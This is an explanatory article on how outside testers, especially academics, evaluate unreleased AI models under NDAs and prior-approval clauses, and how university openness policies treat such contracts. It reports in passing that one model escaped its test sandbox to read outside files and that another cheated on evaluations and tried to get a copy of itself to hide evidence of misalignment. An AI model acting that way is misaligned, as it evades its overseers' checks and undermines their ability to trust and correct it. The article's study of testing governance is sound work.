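# Academic publication norms and confidential testing of AI models before release

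## What is pre-deployment testing, and why do academics take part?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model's capabilities, risks or safeguards before the public can use it. Testers try to learn, for example, whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a protected computer network on its own, and whether the safeguards against such uses can be bypassed. The company that built the model does most of this work. Some companies also bring in outside testers, who may be individuals or organisations, partly to catch what their own staff have missed and partly because the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own product.

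Some outside testers work for government institutes, specialist nonprofits or security firms, while academic testers work or study at universities. The company's contract restricts what academic testers may reveal, but their employers, degrees and careers depend on results that other people can read and check. The other testers mostly avoid this conflict.

### How a test runs

*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, prepares for external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system on purpose to find its flaws. Staff first decide which risks they want examined and who has the expertise. They then pick the version of the model that testers will use, write instructions and set up an interface.

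Before seeing anything confidential, the tester signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal information it defines as confidential. These agreements affect testers' daily work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and its staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model may see what it writes, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

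The tester then gets access to a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its development. Testing an early snapshot, without safeguards, shows what the underlying model can do. But as Ahmad and colleagues point out, the developer may change the model so much afterwards that the results no longer apply. For this reason, a company may supply more than one version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

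Testers can usually send the model prompts and read its answers, but cannot see its internal workings. Some use a programming interface, which lets them run large batches of automated prompts, and others use the chat product that customers will see. Their instructions may name particular threats to examine or leave them free to explore. The testing window, from first access to the date the findings are due, lasts days rather than weeks, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

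Testers first report their findings privately to the developer. OpenAI usually asks its red teamers for the prompt and the model's answer, the category of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Its staff then decide whether an answer breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They may also turn the testers' prompts into automated tests for later models, as they did with the image generator DALL-E 3, so the company can keep using a tester's work long after the tester has left.

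At release, the public learns about a model mainly from its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's testing, risks and safeguards. The developer decides how much space in it to give outsiders. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic disclosed that during external testing "a partner" had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

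Finally, the tester may publish a separate account, but only if the contract allows it. METR did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The report opens with a note that METR worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the text. In its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks of sensitive intellectual property.

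### Three kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into three forms, which require very different things from an academic.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test an early version of the model and reaches its own conclusion about a particular capability. For GPT-5, such teams examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work and how far it could carry out cyberattacks. This form of testing is the closest to research and the most likely to yield a paper, but it is also the hardest to do from a university department. A team with only days to work needs tests that are built and debugged before the model arrives, and staff who can drop everything else when it does. That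 is probably beyond a professor with a teaching load and one doctoral student, though a research group that already maintains a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in the right field could manage it.

In a methodology review, outsiders judge the company's own experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, OpenAI retrained copies of it to behave as badly as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. Academics know this kind of work well because it resembles refereeing a paper. The reviewers' contribution is public in this case, but it appears in OpenAI's publication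 rather than one of their own.

The third form is probing by subject experts. OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, and to rate in surveys how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This form is the most practical for academics, because it draws on what they already know and requires no engineering team. It also leaves them with the least to publish, because the company designs the survey, holds the answers and reports the result.

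### The GPT-4 tests of 2022 and 2023

GPT-4 is the best-documented example of a model that academics tested before release, and one of the earliest. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI had engaged more than 50 experts by the release in March 2023, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or experience, and acknowledged that this favoured highly educated people and those with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

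Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most had received about $100 an hour. The newspaper listed 14 interviewees, ten of them with a university or college affiliation, including two doctoral researchers. This suggests that academics formed a large part of the group, although the interviewees were not a random sample.

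One of them was Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester. White examined whether GPT-4 could help someone do dangerous chemistry, particularly when connected to outside sources such as scientific papers. He found that it could, and told Murgia there was "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model before launch. Several testers of military and security risks noticed its answers becoming safer while they were still testing.

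The exercise seems to have succeeded in finding problems early, but it was thin as research. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...* that Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who assessed military risks, spent about 10 hours on direct testing. Nobody rigorously compared the speed of GPT-4 with that of other ways of finding the same information. Outsiders also could not examine the weapons testing, because OpenAI gave few specific examples in that part of the system card and none of the testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of particular tests. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with that part of the work, explained that the aim was to inform good-faith readers "without informing bad actors".

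The academics were paid, though not much by consultants' standards, and OpenAI thanked them in the acknowledgements, adding that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans. Kahn valued the chance to bring policymakers and technologists into the same conversation. Access to the model was probably the greater attraction for anyone who studies these risks, because some questions can only be answered by testing a version that is never released to the public. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards on the public version can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may leave researchers with too few results for sound statistics.

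OpenAI later made an offer that was closer to ordinary research. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* encouraged applicants to build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of serious harm, on questions they chose themselves. The company said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing, which suggests that it wanted ideas from these researchers more than judgements on a particular release.

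### Who does the testing in 2026

The number of outside testers grew after GPT-4. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Since then, specialist organisations have become the most visible outside testers, but developers' own staff still do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

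The same few organizations recur among outside testers. OpenAI's 2025 account of its testing partners mentions METR; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its users did not set); Irregular, which tests cyberattack skills; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It mentions no university. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has published 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers, and accepts no payment for them.

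There seems to be no published figure for universities' share of pre-deployment testing. Ahmad and colleagues count academic groups among possible red teamers, and individual professors may well sit on expert panels that a system card describes without naming anyone. Universities appear to supply people for testing but rarely take part as institutions. To change this, Robbins (2026) proposes in *Toward University AI Testing Stations* that universities check models for factual reliability, and treats safety as the concern of bodies like METR.

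The companies also choose who can test their models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since METR has evaluated several Chinese models with no company involvement. But it is close to true before release, because nobody can test a private model without its owner's consent.

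Outside testing is expanding. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both extending their work with outside evaluators. Some of the growth is in embedded assessment, in which evaluators receive access much like an employee's and typically work in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have since signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling on every leading AI company to admit such evaluators and leave them full editorial control. Embedding might give outsiders a far better view of the risks, but it would be awkward for academics who have to teach on campus.

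### What academic publication norms are for

Academics insist on publishing partly because their careers depend on it, but also because each of the customs at stake serves a purpose.

Open methods let a reader judge whether a result follows from the work behind it. For a model test, the reader needs to know which version the tester used, with what tools, how hard the tester tried to draw out the capability, and how the scoring worked. OpenAI accepts much of this in principle, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a very similar list of what assessments of advanced models should disclose. Replication, in which a second group repeats the work, also exposes errors and lucky results that careful reading would not catch. But it requires the same model to stay available, and a company may withdraw that version as soon as the test is over.

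In peer review, a journal or conference selects other specialists to assess a paper, and they can demand more evidence or reject it. The process is slow and misses a lot, but the authors do not control the outcome. System cards do not go through this process. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct results from a misconfigured health evaluation. To its credit, OpenAI logged the changes openly, but it wrote, edited and corrected the card itself.

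Peer review takes months, so researchers in fast-moving fields post preprints, which are public drafts that have not yet passed review. A preprint lets others use or challenge a finding within days. It also records when the finding became public, which matters because credit for a discovery conventionally goes to whoever makes it public first. This convention, called priority, gives researchers a reason to disclose quickly. A tester under an NDA can find a behaviour first and still lose the credit to a group that finds it after the model's release. Doctoral students must also let examiners question their thesis and the evidence for it, and the university normally places the finished thesis in a library, where anyone can read it.

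Confidential testing conflicts with these customs in three ways. The company's launch date leaves days for work that would ordinarily take a university researcher months. The contract can require secrecy about the model's answers as well as the company's technical details, and so can cover the data that a paper would report. Finally, some true findings are information hazards, meaning that spreading them could help someone do harm, and neither a longer test nor a more permissive contract would change that. White's chemistry results would have been dangerous to print in full even if OpenAI had placed no restrictions on him, and a referee or thesis examiner would have needed the dangerous details to verify them.

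## What do testing contracts let a researcher publish?

A developer that reviews a tester's draft may have one of two powers. Under a confidentiality review, the developer can ask the tester to remove the developer's confidential information, but the tester decides what happens to everything else. Under prior approval, the tester can't publish anything until the developer agrees, and the developer can refuse the whole text. The two can look the same in practice if the developer uses its veto only to protect trade secrets, but prior approval also lets it block a finding that embarrasses it.

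OpenAI's published terms provide for approval before publication. METR, which has worked under an approval requirement several times, says OpenAI has in practice only checked for confidential material.

### The wording OpenAI published

OpenAI attached three contract passages to its November 2025 article on external testing. It called them "illustrative excerpts", and they seem to come from more than one agreement. Two of them (the supplier terms, below) call the tester a "Supplier" who performs "Services". The third (the researcher terms) refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and defines its exceptions differently. A tester's actual contract may not match any of them. The supplier and researcher terms also differ on a point that matters a great deal to academics.

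The supplier terms begin by allowing testers to use their work for "research, academic publication, scientific and/or educational purposes". Depending on the agreement, testers either keep this right or get it back from OpenAI as a licence. A licence implies that under some contracts OpenAI owns the results and testers publish them with its permission.

OpenAI allows publication only under certain conditions. The use must not be commercial, which an ordinary journal article satisfies and a paid consultancy report might not. The text must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without its prior written agreement. Even if the text contains nothing confidential, the tester must submit it for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The published wording lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for a reply, so a tester who hears nothing back cannot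 publish. In the article containing this wording, OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Accuracy is a much broader ground than confidentiality, since a developer and a tester can honestly disagree about what a result means.

OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the tester created or discovered by using them. If a chemist asks an unreleased model her own question, both the answer and her discovery that it is wrong are OpenAI's confidential information.

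Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date of publication, not the date of the test. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it "at the time of Supplier's proposed publication date", so a release can allow the tester to publish results collected beforehand. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so results from earlier versions stay confidential even after OpenAI releases the final one.

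The other supplier passage, a general confidentiality clause, is wider still. It covers whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research, all of the tester's work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. Testers may use this information only to perform their services for OpenAI, so any research use depends on the publication licence. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the tester can show they already had, or that they properly obtained from someone else. The exception for prior possession could be valuable to an academic. A tester who can prove they had a set of test questions before the contract can presumably still use it elsewhere, whereas questions written during the test may count as work product.

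The contract terms are also confidential, so a tester who publishes a paper cannot quote the clause that governed its publication, even to a journal editor who asks how independent the work was. OpenAI printed excerpts from its terms, so later testers can at least point to the public wording.

The researcher terms are less restrictive. Confidentiality lapses two years after each piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. In most legal systems, a trade secret is roughly information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished training method would probably qualify, but it is much less clear that a two-year-old snapshot's failure on a chemistry question would. It is also unclear from the published wording who decides, so a cautious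 tester would probably ask OpenAI even after two years.

The researcher terms let academics publish some results without asking OpenAI. A non-commercial research or academic publication may include information "resulting from the version" that OpenAI has made generally available, but results from any other version need OpenAI's written approval. Confidentiality also doesn't cover information that the tester's colleagues develop independently, without access to the confidential material. If a university signed the contract, another member of the department could therefore run a similar experiment on the public model and publish it. Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

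### A worked example with three results

Suppose a university chemist tests a model for OpenAI in March, and OpenAI releases it in April. She has one result from the released version, one from a snapshot a few weeks older, and one from a helpful-only version without safeguards. In June she wants to submit a paper that contains all three.

| Result | Supplier terms | Researcher terms |
|---|---|---|
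| From the released version | After release, with OpenAI's written approval of the text | After release, without OpenAI's consent |
| From the earlier snapshot | Only if OpenAI permits the disclosure and approves the text, with no end date | With OpenAI's written approval, or without it two years after the disclosure if the result is not a trade secret |
| From the version without safeguards | Only if OpenAI permits the disclosure and approves the text, with no end date | With OpenAI's written approval, or without it two years after the disclosure if the result is not a trade secret |

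These answers assume that nothing in the unpublished parts of the contracts changes them.

The chemist can probably publish the result from the released version in some form, whatever she signed. OpenAI said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators may publish without its approval if they run their evaluations independently on the deployed model. She could therefore repeat her experiment in May through an ordinary account. Repeating it would be wise even under the researcher terms, because OpenAI added that results from the red-teaming period "are under NDA / require prior approval". That answer separates results by when the tester obtained them, while the researcher terms separate them by version, so the two treat a result obtained in March from the version released in April differently.

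She can't do the same with the snapshot, because she can no longer use it. By comparing it with the released model, she could have shown whether OpenAI fixed the problem she reported in March, which is arguably the most interesting thing an outside tester could tell the public. Without OpenAI's agreement, she can publish only her results from the released model.

The same contract terms apply to the result from the version without safeguards, but in practice she is less likely to be able to publish it. OpenAI has little reason ever to release such a version. It may also have a good safety reason to stop her from publishing if her result would help someone make a weapon. The two-year limit in the researcher terms applies regardless of that danger, so a hazardous result that was not a trade secret would become publishable on the same day as a harmless one.

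In a real test it can also be hard to tell which version of a model produced a result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, it received one snapshot on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the later snapshot was the final one. The next day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected METR's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. A tester who did not record the version and date of every run might struggle to prove that a given result came from the released model.

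### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol all needed OpenAI's approval, and they are the best examples of how this right of approval works in practice.

When a reader on the discussion site LessWrong asked about the redactions in METR's GPT-5 report, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed them. METR had cut details and exact wording from its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that it sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust him on that, but the list is specific, and the checklist and interim report are plausible subjects for a confidentiality review. Removing the reasoning extracts is harder to justify, because they are research data that another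 specialist might have read differently.

The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how confidential information can become part of a public conclusion. METR wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It started from the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR then extended the past trend to get a worst case of roughly 13.5 hours by April 2026. It treated 20 hours as a safe upper bound, which was still below the level at which it would expect catastrophic risk from the threats it was studying.

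The calculation depended on how long OpenAI might have had similar models in internal use before release. METR had assumed 60 days. OpenAI then gave it confidential information that, METR wrote, allowed "a more confident determination". METR's report includes a table of OpenAI's assurances, and most entries summarise what OpenAI asserted, for example that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. The entry for the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound records only that OpenAI shared confidential information about them, so readers can't tell why METR was satisfied. METR was open about this, and about not having verified the assurances independently. It probably could not have done better under the contract, but a journal referee might well have rejected that step of the argument.

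In its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidentiality and intellectual property problems and would not be "approving conclusions about safety or risk". METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it could freely publish any part of the work that depended only on what was now public. But it told readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR advised the public not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

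OpenAI seems to have kept to the understanding. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that it had detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same software. It also reported that, in incidents OpenAI had shared with it, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A company that used its approval right to protect its image would surely have wanted those passages removed. But METR's overall verdict was reassuring, because it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. We cannot tell from these reports what OpenAI would do with a draft that concluded, a week before a launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

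Approval was also quick. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on 14 November and published on 19 November. OpenAI cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples of work published after its review. These are specialist organisations, and OpenAI was also summarising their findings in its own system cards. An academic who submits a paper four months after the launch might wait longer for approval, because by then OpenAI has no deadline of its own.

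### Is prior approval reasonable?

There are good reasons for some kind of review before publication. METR argues that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will keep them confidential, and its own access supports this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and information about internal incidents. A company would be reluctant to share such material if it could not check what the tester planned to publish. Accidental leaks, which worry METR, are also a real risk, because an outsider cannot always tell which details would interest a competitor. The developer also sometimes knows things about the test that the tester does not, as the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed. If METR had published on 11 November without speaking to OpenAI, its results might have been wrong through no fault of its own.

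But these arguments support letting the developer read and comment on a draft and remove its own secrets. OpenAI could have warned METR about the bug without having the power to stop the report. A defender of prior approval might fairly reply that the two sides will sometimes disagree about what is confidential, and that someone must have the final say because publication can't be undone. That would justify a veto over the disputed passage, but not over the whole text.

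The main objection to a general veto is that if a developer can block bad news, the absence of bad news is weak evidence of safety, even if the developer has never blocked anything. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because OpenAI could abandon the understanding as soon as keeping it was against its interests. METR is also in a much better position than most testers to hold a company to its word. Unlike a chemist working alone, it is well known and publishes regularly, so people would notice if an expected report failed to appear.

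Confidentiality also makes testers careful about what they say outside their reports. METR instructs its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. This is sensible for an organisation that wants to keep its access, but it keeps some of the best-informed people out of public arguments about a model. The limits can be unclear even to those involved. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one commenter explained why it had taken so much engineering work to give METR access to an Anthropic model. The comment was about server uptime and changing points of contact, but it began, "I can comment on this (I think without breaking NDA)".

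Prior approval is at least an improvement on earlier terms. METR did its first work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude under NDA, and had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs", according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. More recently, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without getting the right to approve the public text. They did control which of their non-public information appeared in it, which is close to a confidentiality review. This arrangement undermines the claim that developers will grant deep access only in exchange for a veto, at least when they already trust the evaluator.

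### When the agreement itself is secret

Some agreements have prevented researchers from revealing that they had access at all. In a post on the Alignment Forum, collected in *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, Freedman recalls that OpenAI gave a small group of safety researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. She thought the group had five to ten members, so it was probably separate from the panel of more than 50 experts. OpenAI did not advertise the programme, and the researchers had to sign an NDA about its existence. Freedman had the impression that OpenAI wanted to hide the existence of GPT-4 itself. OpenAI has since released the group from the agreement, but she says she has no proof of any of this beyond her word.

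Her account is believable, and if she guessed OpenAI's reason correctly, it was an ordinary commercial one that would have expired when the model came out. Until then, such an NDA delays a paper and also prevents a researcher who comments publicly on OpenAI from telling readers about the relationship, which they have no reason to suspect.

That problem became public in January 2025 with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The contract was for building a test, not for testing an unreleased model, but it raised the same difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's role emerged only in December, when the company announced its o3 model's record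 score. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support.

According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor then complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known about Epoch's link to OpenAI. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had restricted Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" to be able to tell contributors.

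The mathematicians had good reason to want to know about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch held back to check models independently. Yet a news report in November had said that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Besiroglu told critics that OpenAI had agreed not to use them in training, but only verbally. None of this proves that OpenAI broke the agreement or that o3's score was inflated. But some contributors had helped build a test for a company without being able to decide whether they wanted to, and outsiders had judged the benchmark's independence without information they needed about OpenAI's involvement.

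In this case and METR's, the contract restricted the outsiders, but the promise that protected them was informal. An academic who negotiates a testing contract would do well to get the promises in writing too, starting with permission to name the company, describe the access and declare any payment. A developer should lose little by giving this permission once the model is public.

### What other companies allow

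OpenAI receives most of the scrutiny here largely because it published the wording of its terms. That scrutiny does not mean its terms are the industry's worst. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a diverse set of outside testers.

The institute's 2025 survey asked companies to choose from a range of publication arrangements, from free publication after release to findings that stay internal. OpenAI selected several. It let evaluators publish tests of the deployed model freely, but they could publish tests from the red-teaming period only after review. It also published excerpts or its own summaries in system cards. It showed evaluators the summaries first but kept the final say over the content. It did not select the option of committing in advance to print an outsider's report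 without redactions.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did select that option, together with free publication after release. As stated, these are the most generous terms in the survey. But Zhipu also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators and preferred not to name them, so it may have been describing a plan. Elon Musk's xAI answered that it had commissioned no independent testing of this kind before release, so the question did not apply.

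It is harder to establish what Anthropic, Google and Meta allow. None of the three answered the July 2025 survey, and neither did the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Anthropic did respond to a later edition, and its written comments in the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) referred readers to its system cards and transparency web page for information on external testing.

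In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions Anthropic had made for the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR again used non-public material, and it published its judgement that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic either had no veto over that text or did not use it. However, both reviews assessed Anthropic's arguments, and a company might tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than publication of an unreleased model's answers, which an academic tester would usually need to publish.

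## Would a university accept these terms?

Most universities with an openness policy would probably not sign OpenAI's supplier terms as published. These universities usually let a company check a paper for its own secrets, but they do not let it decide whether the paper is published, and some also refuse secret contracts. A professor who wants to test an unreleased model may have to get the terms changed, ask the university for an exception, or do the work privately.

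### Who signs

Professors generally cannot sign research contracts on their university's behalf. At Stanford, offices such as the Industrial Contracts Office negotiate these agreements, and only they can sign them, according to the university's guide to confidentiality agreements, *Export Controls* (2021). Under Harvard's *Policy on Publications* (2011), the lead researcher must first approve any terms on confidentiality or sponsor review and make sure everyone else on the project accepts them.

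A company may ask for an NDA before it reveals anything, and a Stanford researcher often signs it as an individual. The researcher must still follow Stanford's research rules, and Stanford warns that companies' NDAs frequently break them. An NDA needs no further review if it uses Stanford's template or has substantively the same terms. OpenAI's supplier terms would probably need review, because they cover who owns the tester's work, and Stanford wants its contracts office to review any NDA with an ownership clause.

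A professor also can't accept a university contract that has no publication restrictions and then privately promise the company to hold back a paper. The University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* forbids employees from agreeing to publication restrictions in side agreements, even verbal ones.

### What Stanford refuses

Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969) is a faculty senate policy, last revised in 2016, that bars research requiring secrecy. A project requires secrecy if any of these conditions holds:

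- Some part of the documents that establish the project is not freely publishable.
- The sponsor is likely to restrict publication for more than 90 days while it checks for confidential information.
- The work needs confidential data so central that a group member without access could not take a full part in it.

OpenAI's supplier terms meet the first condition because the terms themselves are confidential. They may also meet the second, since they set no deadline for OpenAI's reply.

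The condition about central data is a more basic obstacle, because the tester is studying the confidential model itself. A doctoral student who could not see the model's answers could hardly contribute. In separate guidance, Stanford permits NDAs only for information "substantially remote from the intellectually significant portions of the research". Read strictly, this would rule out testing an unreleased model under any NDA, however generous the publication clause.

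Stanford's rules can also be read more permissively. They let researchers protect confidential information that an outsider has supplied, and let the outsider examine the draft. The outsider must work quickly, object only to protect information it supplied earlier, and identify the exact sentences at issue. Stanford might accept testing with this kind of confidentiality review if everyone in the research group could use the model.

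It is unclear whether a developer has "supplied" a model's answers, because the tester wrote the questions and the answers did not exist until she asked them. If the answers count as supplied information, the developer could ask her to remove her whole dataset. If they don't, the developer could not protect even an answer that revealed a trade secret. A workable contract would have to specify which answers are confidential and for how long.

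Stanford is particularly strict with students. Under its policy, no student should begin a thesis that has a substantial chance of ending up secret, and the university will not award a degree for a secret thesis. Stanford also disregards scholarly work in appointments and promotions unless the entire Advisory Board, which reviews those decisions, can examine it. A private report to OpenAI would therefore not help a professor's case for promotion.

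The university's dean of research may approve a delay of more than 90 days if it is in the best interests of the research. The request must explain why the delay is needed, who will control publication, and how the researcher will be able to publish within a defined period "regardless of other considerations". The two-year limit in OpenAI's researcher terms comes close to meeting the last requirement. But trade secrets stay confidential for longer, so a dean might reasonably ask OpenAI to identify them in advance.

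Even with the dean's approval, a professor is not allowed to involve a student or trainee if the delay could hold up a thesis or a trainee's publications. The professor might therefore have to run the tests without the doctoral students who would normally do much of the work.

### How other universities compare

Harvard gives sponsors less review time than Stanford does, up to 30 days for a paper or talk and another 30 when necessary. Longer delays need the provost's approval. The sponsor may comment but may not demand unilateral changes, though the researcher must delete confidential information covered by an earlier agreement. Harvard also protects the right to discuss results informally with students and colleagues, which would be hard to reconcile with an NDA that covers every answer a model gives.

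The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* (2012) allows 60 days for comments and confidentiality checks, and no more than 90 days in total if the sponsor also wants to protect intellectual property. Oregon refuses any restriction that gives a sponsor a veto, but researchers can apply for exceptions. A mostly faculty committee considers whether the work would substantially benefit the public despite the restriction, and whether it would delay any student's graduation. Safety testing has a good claim to public benefit. Oregon also has a faster procedure for contributions to "standardized tests or standardized assessments". A benchmark for AI models might qualify under a literal reading, although the university probably meant exams for people.

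The University of Michigan seems the most willing to negotiate. Its *Openness in Research and Publications Restrictions* requires the consent of the department chair, the dean and finally the vice president for research before the university accepts a publication delay of more than 180 days or a sponsor's demand for prior approval. But Michigan does not conduct research under an agreement whose existence must stay secret, so the NDA that hid Rachel Freedman's early access to GPT-4 would have broken Michigan's rules as well as Stanford's if a university had signed it.

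The 2014 text of Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* (2008) is the least flexible. The restrictions it lists as unacceptable include requiring outside approval of results and excluding members of the university from a project. It allows rare exceptions, only for research that is critically important to the university's mission and serves a "demonstrable greater good".

Even a sympathetic administrator might take longer to approve an exception than the developer allows for the whole test. A university that wanted to take part regularly would do better to negotiate a standing agreement before any particular model was ready.

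### Which testing clauses would pass?

The ratings below are an interpretation of the published policies, not a legal finding, and a university's lawyers might disagree. "Negotiable" means that clearer wording or administrative approval might be enough. "Barred" means that at least one of these universities prohibits the clause without a special exception.

| Testing clause | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
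| The developer checks a draft for its own secrets by a fixed deadline | Acceptable | Stanford, Harvard and University of Oregon allow this within their time limits |
| The developer suggests corrections but the researcher decides | Acceptable | The same three universities let sponsors comment |
| Results stay confidential until the model's release | Negotiable | The contract would need a final date in case the release is late or never happens |
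| Confidentiality lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets | Negotiable | Stanford's dean can approve a long delay, but would want a definite end |
| The developer must approve the whole text | Barred | University of Oregon and Northeastern University refuse this, though University of Michigan considers it case by case |
| All the model's answers and the tester's findings are confidential | Barred | Removing them could leave nothing to publish |
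| The contract's terms are confidential | Barred | Stanford treats this as secrecy; the other policies are less explicit |
| The agreement's existence is secret | Barred | Stanford and University of Michigan require freedom to disclose it |
| Foreign students may not take part | Barred | Northeastern University and University of California reject such restrictions |
| A student's thesis must wait for the developer's approval | Barred | Stanford and Harvard protect students from such delays |

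Developers could remove several of these obstacles without losing much. For example, OpenAI has already published part of its contract wording, so letting a university disclose the rest would not be a large step. Giving up control over the model's answers would be harder, because a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to hide an unreleased model's abilities until launch.

### Export law and the freedom to publish

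In the United States, accepting prior approval can also change a project's legal status. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of certain technology and software, including "deemed exports", which occur when someone reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. According to the glossary in Stanford's *Export Controls*, foreign persons include students on F-1 and J-1 visas and employees on H-1B visas, but not permanent residents. Without an exemption, a research group might have to check its members' immigration status before discussing a result.

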